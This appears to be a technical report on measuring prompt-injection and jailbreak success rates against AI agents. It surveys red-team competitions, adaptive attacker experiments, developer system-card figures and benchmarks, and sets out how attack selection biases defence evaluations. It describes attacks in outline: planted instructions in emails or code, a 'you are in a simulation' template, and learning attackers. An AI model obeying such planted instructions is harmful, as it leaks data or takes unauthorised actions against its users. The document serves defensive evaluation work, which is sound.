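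The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes that tries are independent and all cases equally hard, predicts 38% for ten tries and 99% for 100. Differences in difficulty between cases always lower the success rate over many tries below the formula's prediction, provided that the chance of success in each case stays the same from one try to the next. An attacker who learns from failures raises the success rate instead, because later tries are then more likely to work than earlier ones.

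### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

Public competitions provide some of the largest records of repeated attacks because hundreds of people can make as many attempts as they like. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in the data it read. They tried to make the agents leak private records or make forbidden tool calls, among other goals. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

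How vulnerable the agents look depends on whether success is measured per attempt, per user session or per target behaviour. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The average ASR per session, which presumably could contain several attempts, was 12.7%, with 27.1% for planted instructions and 5.7% for direct messages. The ASR per target behaviour was 100% for every model, because with so many attempts, participants got each model to show each behaviour at least once. This last measure therefore could not distinguish between the models.

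Zou and colleagues then built a fixed benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and behaviour. When they ran the benchmark on 19 models, a single query produced a violation for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. An evaluator testing a defence on one of these agents in 2025 would have learned most by allowing only a few queries.

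The competition's rates are harder to compare than the benchmark's. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, after participants had had time to find attacks that worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's ASR.

### The indirect injection arena

Gray Swan's later competition covered only indirect prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues used 41 scenarios, in which the agents called tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. The attacker saw the conversation so far and could fill in one piece of text, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the reply to the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

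Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The overall ASR was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission.

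In the main results, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly over the scenarios and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, as in the example where attacks never succeed in half of the cases, though participants may also have neglected some scenarios.

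Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and this can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, and on each an attacker finds a working text after 100 failures. On the first model the attacker moves on, and the ASR is one in 101, or 1%. On the second the attacker submits 20 slight variations that also work, and the ASR is 21 in 121, or 17%. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but this does not catch variations. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, accounts for 63 near-identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

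The organisers hid the models' names, gave each participant a random default model, and found that most models had 130 to 160 attackers. Models with more attackers did not clearly have a higher ASR, and the order of the models stayed largely stable. Large differences, like the one between 0.5% and 8.5%, are therefore probably real. Small differences are much less certain than one would expect from the sample size, because the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. The published 95% interval for tool-calling scenarios, 4.68% to 4.96%, is too narrow if it was calculated as though every attempt were independent.

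The rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, described earlier, removes the differences in effort. Opus 4.5 again had the lowest ASR, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the competition, had an ASR of 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). The test has a bias of its own, because the set contains 344 attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5. It also runs each attack only once, so it can't show how the ranking would change if an attacker tried again.

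### Attackers that learn from the agent's replies

Human attackers differ in skill and persistence, but an evaluator can give an attacking language model the same number of tries in every case. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gave the attacking model up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios, such as triaging support tickets or reviewing code. The attacker saw all of its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model started afresh each round. Every combination of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as attacker and defender was run five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs. The defenders had no real tools, and their output was checked, mostly automatically, for forbidden decisions or leaked data.

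The table shows the share of runs that the attacker had won by each round.

| Defender | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

In an ICML abstract, Jain and colleagues report slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. After a single round, all three models are at the ceiling. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 switch order between rounds 10 and 15, but the differences are too small to rank them. A broader scoring rule that also counts secrets quoted in refusals reverses their order after 15 rounds, with Opus 4.6 at 15.2% and GPT-5.4 at 10.8%.

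The rise over the rounds comes mainly from learning. In a control experiment with three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 runs, while attackers who had the same 15 tries but no memory of the previous ones won none. The first-round figures may also understate how well a single try works, because Jain and colleagues took them from the 15-round runs, where an attacker with 14 more tries can use the first as a probe.

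The same attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds, so evaluators should state whether each try starts a new session. Assuming new sessions is reasonable for an assistant that handles each email separately, but it may overstate the risk for one that keeps a long history.

The extra rounds allowed Jain and colleagues to test a defence, an added paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Over six scenarios, attacks succeeded in 110 of 270 runs without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it. In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 runs to none. In a scenario about protecting another user's password, they stayed at 18 in 45. A test with one try per run would probably have missed the defence's effects, since first tries almost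 never worked in the main experiment.

A competition also used the same scenarios. Participants wrote prompts and software around one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and each run had ten rounds. The organisers' basic defender, which served as the baseline, lost 29.6% of its runs. Excluding two entries with many technical failures, the participants' defenders lost between 8.5% and 32.2%. With this weaker model, defences could do better or worse than the baseline.

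### Sudden failures after long resistance

An attack success rate that stays flat over the first few hundred attempts may rise later. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each to extract secrets from a chatbot's instructions. The attacker was the user and the chatbot had no tools, so the rates do not apply to indirect injection. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely, though several had leaked fragments. In longer runs, a filter on the user's input failed in round 39, delimiters in round 84 and a sandwich defence in round 277. Each failed abruptly after a long period in which almost nothing leaked.

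An evaluator who stopped after 25 rounds could not have predicted these failures by extending the curve. Because each defence had only one long run, the exact order in which the defences failed could be luck.

With a filter on the chatbot's output, the scoring program counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but this mostly shows that the filter and the scoring program check for the same thing. The filter blocks replies that contain text from the instructions, and the scoring program counts a leak only when it finds the secrets or other parts of those instructions word for word. Both would have missed a secret spelled backwards, so Deep and colleagues go too far in treating the result as proof that such filters work.

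### The strength of the attacker

Two attackers with the same number of tries can produce very different results. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 100 invented scenarios in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). In each scenario, the attacker tries to make the agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request, for example to record a patient's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless calls to measure whether a model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action.

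The attacker is a swarm of 16 copies of a language model, working in eight pairs. The copies share notes and can see each other's best attempts. Each copy may test 20 texts on the target, so the full budget is 320 queries per scenario. The table gives the ASR within 150 queries for some of the pairings.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
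|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Argon resisted every attack by Flash attackers, so an evaluator using them could not have measured the effect of any defence added to Argon. When the attacker was also Argon, the Argon agent resisted 87% of attacks within 150 queries and 66% within the full 320. But Argon is too strong an attacker for testing a defence on Kimi K3 or Gemini 3.6 Flash, because its attacks on them almost always succeed. The best attacker depends on the agent being tested, just as the best question difficulty in item response theory depends on the test-taker's ability.

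The attack success rate (ASR) against Argon rose from 13% at 150 queries to 34% at 320. If attempts were independent and succeeded at a constant rate, the ASR would have reached about 26%. The extra eight points are consistent with an attacker that improves over successive attempts, but with 100 scenarios they could also be due to chance.

Attackers can also learn from one case to the next, which the number of tries per case doesn't capture. In the main tests, the swarm started with a fixed list of strategies that had worked before. In a variation, it started with an empty list and added each new success. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, this raised Argon's success rate within 150 queries from 66% to 95%. The cases were then no longer independent, so their order could affect the result.

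The high rates depend on the test as well as the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external safeguards in the main tests, and models may be less wary of harmless actions than of harmful ones. In a separate test with the safeguards on, the swarm method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 queries per scenario. The tests differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

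### Developers' tables by attempt and setting

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks varied widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

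If all scenarios had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have pushed the cumulative rate past 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Evidently, all 200 attempts failed in some scenarios. The two rates after 200 attempts would fit attacks succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios without the safeguards and 8 of 14 with them. If the test was that small, the apparent benefit of the safeguards comes from three scenarios and could be due to chance.

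Anthropic's browser tests show the ceiling more clearly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial online summary of the company's figures, reports an ASR for Opus 4.6 of 80.4% without safeguards and 7.4% with them. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the ASR was 0.7% (a single success out of 148) without safeguards and zero with them. The safeguards may work equally well on both models, but the test can show their effect only on Opus 4.6.

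Success rates from different documents often measure different things. Anthropic's page about browser defences gives an ASR of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, a tenth of the later figure for Opus 4.6. The 8.0% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded when an adaptive attacker had 100 tries in each environment, while the figures for Opus 4.6 appear to count whole cases. If the tries were independent, an 8% chance of success on each would make at least one success in 100 nearly certain. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.6 was weaker.

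The same page shows that the test could distinguish between two versions of a defence. The old safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's ASR only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

Developers also differ in what they publish, according to a VentureBeat comparison of documents up to May 2026. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, with several limits on the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta's results for its Llama models came from AgentDojo without repeated attempts.

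OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports few failures when attacks arrive directly in the chat but more when they arrive through tools and external content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A developer that reported only direct attacks would make its model look closer to the ceiling than it is. Kurakin and colleagues cite a safety report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in which recent Gemini models and some Claude models have an attack success rate (ASR) below 1% on attacks from the indirect injection arena.

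Results below 1% on these attacks may be partly due to developers training their models to resist them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks that had succeeded against its models, to help make those models more robust. A model trained on such attacks could resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones. Argon's 34% against the swarm is consistent with this, though the swarm also had different goals and far more attempts.

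### A benchmark that became too easy

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in agent safety tests, the model improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

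In the card, Anthropic also replaces the benchmark that grew out of the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic dropped it because Claude models had nearly saturated it. In 2025, ten queries from that benchmark were enough to break most models on nearly every behaviour. Anthropic developed the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely.

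The table combines the figures from TechFeed with those that Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes from the card. The last column shows the rate that the formula for independent attempts predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
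| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.7% |

The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol falls furthest below the formula's prediction, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain scenarios. Attacks succeed about 15 times as often against it as against Opus 5 with one attempt and ten times as often with 15, so the ratio between two models depends on the number of attempts. Other models are further from the ceiling. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

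The new benchmark is already close to its limit for Opus 5. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, an ASR of 0.2% means that about two succeeded, well short of the six that McNemar's test needs. About six would have succeeded against Opus 4.8.

A larger budget helps less here than with an attacker who can adapt, because the set contains only about 40 attacks per scenario. If none of them works on Opus 5 in a given scenario, drawing more of them changes nothing. Success in one of the 28 scenarios would be a rate of 3.6%, so the 2.0% is presumably an average over many possible selections of 15 attacks, and it could come from one or two scenarios. An evaluator who wants to measure a defence on Opus 5 would need attacks that this set doesn't contain.

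## Choosing attacks that the baseline agent does not resist

To measure a defence's effect on a model as resistant as Claude Opus 5, an evaluator needs attacks that succeed against the undefended model. They can look for such attacks in a large collection or have a search program write new ones. Either way, they choose attacks by their results, which can exaggerate the defence's effect, hide it or make one appear where there is none.

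### Four ways to select attacks

Evaluators use four main designs, sometimes in combination.

| Design | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the attacks that beat the baseline agent | Moves this agent away from the ceiling | Keeps attacks that worked by luck and drops any that beat only the defended agent |
| Keep the attacks that beat a panel of other models | Luck on the tested agent plays no part in the choice | The tested agent may resist all of them |
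| Optimise new attacks against each version of the agent | Measures what an adaptive attacker can achieve | The result depends on the search method, and each version faces different text |
| Sample attacks across levels of difficulty | Suits agents of different strengths | Many of the attacks reveal little about any one agent |

To sample across levels of difficulty, an evaluator could sort a collection of attacks by how many models on a panel each one beats, divide it into five bands and draw 40 attacks from each. If only attacks in the strongest band ever beat the tested agent, the other 160 add almost no information about it, but the same set will also work for a weaker agent. The evaluator can also estimate the result for the whole collection, because they know what share of each band they drew. An attack gives the most information about an agent that resists it half the time, so an evaluator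 who roughly knows the agent's level can draw more attacks from the bands around it.

### Attacks that worked by luck

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 attacks on a baseline agent, and each has a 5% chance of success. About 50 succeed, and the evaluator runs those 50 again. Even with no defence, only about 2.5 succeed on average, because each attack still has a 5% chance. If the evaluator had added a useless defence before the second run, the defence would have appeared to prevent about 95% of the attacks that had succeeded.

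Results picked for being extreme are partly due to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In practice, some attacks are better than others, so part of the success does carry over. If attack *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the attacks that worked once will have an expected success rate on the second run of

Σ*pᵢ*² / Σ*pᵢ* = mean of *p* + (variance of *p*) / (mean of *p*)

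Selection therefore raises the ASR only if the attacks differ in strength. In the example above, the variance is zero, so the selected attacks have the same 5% success rate as the whole collection, and the agent is as close to the ceiling as before.

Now suppose that 40 of the 1,000 attacks succeed 80% of the time and the other 960 succeed 2% of the time. About 51 attacks succeed in the first run, 32 from the first group and 19 from the second. About 26 of these 51 succeed when the evaluator runs them again. A useless defence would therefore appear to prevent half of the attacks, and a defence that prevents half would appear to prevent three quarters.

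The simplest remedy is to use the first run only for choosing attacks, then run the chosen attacks again both with and without the defence. In this example, about 26 attacks would succeed without the defence and 13 with it, which is the correct reduction of one half.

Another remedy is to screen the attacks on a separate agent, such as one that uses a different model. An attack that succeeded by chance on that agent has no advantage on the tested one, so the comparison between the two versions starts out fair. However, attacks that work on one model often fail on another.

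Evaluators can also improve the selection with only 51 more runs, by repeating each of the 51 successful attacks once and keeping those that succeed again. This leaves about 26 attacks, nearly all of them strong, which will succeed about 79% of the time in later runs. The evaluator still needs new runs to measure the baseline, because the 26 attacks were chosen for succeeding in both earlier runs.

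An attack can succeed by luck even if the agent always gives the same answer to the same input. For example, it may have worked only because of the order of the tools during selection. If the evaluator keeps that order for the measurement, the attack will succeed every time, and the agent will appear to have a stable weakness. Evaluators should therefore vary such details between selection and measurement.

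### Crowdsourced attacks and a panel of seven models

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduces the b3 benchmark, the largest example of selection with a panel. The security company Lakera built it with the UK AI Security Institute. It covers ten simulated applications, including a travel planner, a code reviewer and a legal assistant. The benchmark gives the model everything it would see at the moment of the attack and scores its next output, without running a whole agent. In six applications, the attack arrives through content such as a web page or a tool description, and in the other four the attacker is the user.

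Each application has three levels of defence. Level 1 has a simple system prompt. Level 2 has a more detailed one and, in some applications, additional harmless data around the attack. Level 3 is the same as level 1 except that the model also acts as a judge to catch attacks.

Bazinska and colleagues collected attacks through an online game with 947 players. Each player attacked one of seven models, assigned at random, and received a score from 0 to 100 for each attempt. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75 and counted as successful. Bazinska and colleagues then ran every successful attack on all seven models and averaged its scores. For each application and level, they kept the seven attacks with the highest averages. This gave them 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the collection.

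An attack that succeeded once by chance on one model will usually have a low average over seven models, so this second round removes many of these attacks. The 210 selected attacks had a mean score of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks that Bazinska and colleagues released publicly. If the 0.56 comes from the same runs used to select the attacks, it is somewhat too high, because the highest of thousands of averages will include some that are high by chance.

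To test a model, Bazinska and colleagues run each application's 21 attacks five times at each of the three levels, for 3,150 runs. They tested 34 models, and the selected attacks left plenty of room for scores to differ. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.25, GPT-5 scored 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.53, where lower is safer.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be much closer to the ceiling. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a test as saturated when it can no longer tell the models of interest apart, which depends on the group of models and on how the evaluator runs the test. A set of attacks that separates this year's models may therefore not separate next year's.

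Bazinska and colleagues also checked whether the way they selected attacks affected the ranking of the models. Players had written their attacks against seven models, which could have put those models at a disadvantage. But the overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers excluded from each model's score the attacks that players had developed on it. In another check, a language model rewrote the attacks for new applications and then back for the original ones, which made them weaker. The rank correlation with the original results was only 0.57, which about one in ten random rankings would reach. Weak attacks may therefore produce a different ranking from strong ones, although the difference could also be noise.

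Choosing attacks by their average score across the seven models excludes an attack that beats only the most robust model, because its average is low. That attack might still be the best one for testing a defence on that model.

### Plain and adversarial versions of the same request

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) selects harmful requests and attack techniques separately. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chat models, not agents. Each model receives a harmful request both in plain form and rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The resilience gap is the increase in the share of unsafe responses from the plain requests to the rewritten ones.

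The requests come from a public set of about 12,000 prompts. Maple and colleagues ran these on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had responded safely and took the top 75 in each of 11 categories of harm. Two reviewers chose 24 from each category, for a total of 264. The unsafe responses suggest that a request can lead to harmful output, and the many safe responses leave room for a jailbreak to produce more unsafe ones.

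The plain requests appear to show regression to the mean. To pass the screening, a request had to draw unsafe responses from at least two of 12 systems, or 16.7%. In the benchmark, the plain requests drew unsafe responses only 11.08% of the time. The benchmark used a different group of systems, so luck during the screening may explain only part of the drop. Regression to the mean doesn't bias the resilience gap, because Maple and colleagues measured both the plain and the rewritten requests on new responses.

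Maple and colleagues tuned the settings for each jailbreak technique on three models that they meant to exclude from the test. They used about 15 prompts from outside the benchmark and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They included one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, in the test by mistake, and they warn that its resilience gap may be too large as a result.

Across the eight tested models, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that it was close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave a smaller share of unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or that the automated judge made mistakes.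 Another possible reason is that two of the three tuning models were small, so the selected settings may work best on small models.

On responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses even if the model were perfectly safe, but the benchmark's averages are 11% and 19%. The judge must therefore raise fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled responses, so evaluators can't use the published error rates to correct the gap between the two averages.

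A resilience gap can also mislead someone who is testing a defence. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 20% of plain requests and 25% of rewritten ones, a gap of five points. A defence that lowers the rate for plain requests to 5% and leaves the rate for rewritten ones unchanged makes the model safer, but it increases the gap to 20 points. Evaluators should report both rates as well as the gap.

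### Attacks tuned to one version of the agent

Running the selected attacks again removes the effect of luck, but the set may still favour one version of the agent. Suppose an attacker can use blunt commands or subtler text. Blunt commands succeed 60% of the time against the baseline agent and 10% against the defended one, because the defence filters out anything that looks like a command. Subtler text succeeds 40% of the time against the baseline agent and 30% against the defended one. The measured benefit of the defence depends on how the evaluator chooses between the two kinds of attack.

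| Attacks used | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the baseline agent (all blunt) | 60% | 10% | 83% |
| Best against the defended agent (all subtle) | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| One shared set, half of each type | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Best against each version separately | 60% | 30% | 50% |

Attacks tuned only to the baseline agent make the defence look better than it is against an attacker who can adapt. Tuning attacks only to the defended agent makes the defence look worse than it is, because the test then leaves out the blunt commands that the defence stops.

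It is fair to test both versions on a shared set of attacks or to tune attacks separately for each, but the two methods measure different things. A shared set shows how the defence changes the agent's response to the same attacks, which matters if attackers send identical text to everyone or if a developer wants to know which attacks the defence stops. Separate tuning, with equal effort for each version, shows how much harder the defence makes it for an attacker who adapts to the system in use to succeed. A company that expects such attackers should base its decision on the result from separate tuning.

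Equal effort means the search uses the same method, starting attacks and number of queries against each version. The evaluator should then measure the final texts on new runs. They can still compare results in pairs if both results in a pair share the same user task and attacker goal, even though the text differs.

A shared set should include attacks chosen on both versions. The b3 benchmark does this for its levels of defence. Each application's 21 attacks include seven chosen at each level, and the model faces all 21 at every level.

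Keeping only the attacks that succeed against the baseline agent can also hide harm caused by a defence. This selection would have excluded at least ten of the eleven attacks that succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 after Ma and colleagues added the ProtectAI filter.

### A 40-case subset for each model

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, combined two of these designs. They chose cases that the baseline agent had failed, then optimised new attacks against each defence. They introduced a defence, RETA, which trains the model to check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request.

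He and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on AgentDojo. They ran fixed attacks on 420 cases, but running adaptive attacks on all of them would have taken too many resources. For each model, they instead picked 40 cases, ten from each of the four environments, in which at least one of six simple fixed attacks had succeeded against the undefended model. They preferred cases where the agent had also completed the user's task. They then ran six adaptive attack methods on the selected cases. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-4B.

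| Defence | Average ASR, fixed attacks (420 cases) | Average ASR, adaptive attacks (40 cases) | Highest ASR of the six adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The fixed attacks in the table are five stronger ones that He and colleagues did not use to choose the cases. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign look about equally effective against them but differ greatly against the adaptive attacks. PIGuard prevented about 90% of otherwise successful fixed attacks and, on average, none of the adaptive ones.

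He and colleagues attribute the higher rates to adaptation, but the cases changed too. PIGuard's 3.3% with fixed attacks corresponds to 14 successes in 420 cases. If all 14 had been among the 40 selected cases, the fixed attacks would have had an ASR of 35% there, though such concentration is unlikely. Fixed attacks succeeded in about 140 cases without a defence, and if the 14 successes against PIGuard were spread evenly over these, about four would be among the selected 40, an ASR of 10%. By this rough estimate, the choice of cases explains the rise from 3% to 10%, and adaptation explains the rest. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would measure the effect of the choice directly.

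The 50.0% comes from the most successful attack on PIGuard, which worked in 20 of the 40 cases, compared with 23 without a defence. Each case changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of six results partly reflects luck, so the average of 33.8% is more reliable.

Llama-3.1-8B stayed near the ceiling even on cases selected for vulnerability. Without a defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded only 14.2% of the time, and one of the six methods succeeded in just one of the 40 cases. Yet He and colleagues had chosen cases in which a fixed attack had already succeeded, so reusing the successful text would probably have worked much more often. A case is vulnerable to particular texts, and a new search may not find one of them.

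This limits what the results can show about defences on Llama-3.1-8B. In 240 adaptive runs, attacks succeeded nine times against RETA and 12 times against Meta SecAlign, which is too close to rank them. On Qwen3-4B, the counts were seven and 30, a much clearer difference, although each total comes from running the same 40 cases six times. RETA may also have had a small advantage, because He and colleagues selected the cases using the same six types of attack that they used to start RETA's training.

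### Whether selected attacks represent real ones

One objection to selecting attacks is that an ASR of 50% on hand-picked attacks does not measure how often real attacks would succeed. Most real attacks may be crude, and a developer could pay for a defence against attacks that hardly anyone uses.

The best evidence about real attacks comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project by the AI search company Perplexity and two universities. The researchers started with more than a million web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. After removing duplicates, they found injections in about 58,000 pages, or 5.3%. The benchmark contains 32,187 of these injections in their original wording, each in a page rewritten to protect privacy, plus 6,488 from an earlier benchmark.

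Chen and colleagues report that some of these attacks, run unchanged, succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. This supports the objection, because many agents would score near the ceiling on a test that used typical attacks. But when an automated attacker revised the same injections in response to the agent's behaviour, its success rate averaged 78.79% across the tested agents and reached as high as 95.41%.

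Security researchers usually reply to the objection by pointing out that attackers choose their attacks too. A criminal whose text fails will try another, and will keep using whatever works. Today's common attacks reflect today's defences, so a defence that stops all of them may only prompt attackers to change their methods. On this view, evaluators should test against the best attack available, and Chen and colleagues' results show how much revision can strengthen an ordinary one.

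This argument is a good reason to use strong attacks, but it doesn't justify every selected set. Attacks that an evaluator picks because they beat the baseline agent are not the worst case for the defended agent, which may be weak against quite different text. The worst case is also of little use for comparing defences, because almost any defence can look worthless if the attacker has enough tries. Evaluators therefore have to assume an attacker with limited resources, and their results apply only to attackers with similar limits. Chen and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful if any attempt within the budget worked, so their figures don't show how reliably the final text would work again.

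How often each type of attack occurs also matters. Suppose a company faces 10,000 crude attacks a year that succeed 2% of the time and ten skilled ones that succeed 60% of the time. It can expect 200 crude attacks and six skilled ones to succeed. A filter that stops 90% of the crude attacks and none of the skilled ones reduces the number of successful attacks from 206 to 26, but would appear useless in a test that used only skilled attacks. Whether the company should buy the filter depends on how much damage each type of attack does.

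A sample of real attacks is also selective. Chen and colleagues found their pages with a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, and kept a page only if language models identified an injection in at least four of six votes. The sample therefore misses injections that these systems failed to recognise, which may be the hardest for a filter to catch. Neither a sample of real attacks nor a set of selected ones gives the rate at which future attacks will succeed, so it makes sense to report results for both.

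### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer has an email agent, a new defence and 1,000 attacks from several sources. They want to know whether the defence at least halves the number of successful attacks when attackers send the same text to everyone. They could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the rules. Before the test, the developer decides on one try per attack, the statistical test and the target range for the baseline ASR. They also run positive controls to check that the environment and the scoring work.
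2. Run a pilot. The developer runs 100 randomly chosen attacks on the baseline agent, and two succeed. The target range is 30% to 70%, where an attack provides at least 84% of the maximum information. An ASR within this range would make selection unnecessary, and a higher one would call for weaker attacks. At 2%, the agent is too close to the ceiling.
3. Run the full set. The developer runs all 1,000 attacks once on each version. Seventeen succeed without the defence and nine with it.
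4. Select. The developer keeps every attack that beat either version. Thirteen beat only the baseline agent, five beat only the defended agent and four beat both, which makes 22.
5. Measure again. The developer runs the 22 attacks ten more times on each version, with the tools in a different order each time.
6. Report both results. The full-set result and the selected one appear side by side, with the raw counts.

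| Attacks | Successes without defence | Successes with defence | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, one run each | 17 of 1,000 (1.7%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 47% |
| The 22 selected, ten new runs each | 87 of 220 (39.5%) | 43 of 220 (19.5%) | 51% |

The full-set result is not significant (McNemar's test, *p* ≈ 0.10). Detecting a halving from 1.7% would take about 2,700 attacks per arm, by the formula for two separate groups. The selected set needed only 440 extra runs, and its baseline ASR is within the target range.

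Choosing attacks that beat either version treats both versions alike. If the defence does nothing, each attack is as likely to be picked for beating one version as the other, and the new runs will show no difference on average. The new runs are essential because the step 3 results overstate how often the chosen attacks succeed. In step 3, the same 22 attacks had success rates of 77% without the defence and 41% with it, about twice the rates in the new runs. If the developer had kept only the 17 attacks that beat the baseline agent and reused the step 3 results, the defence would have appeared to stop 13 of them (76%).

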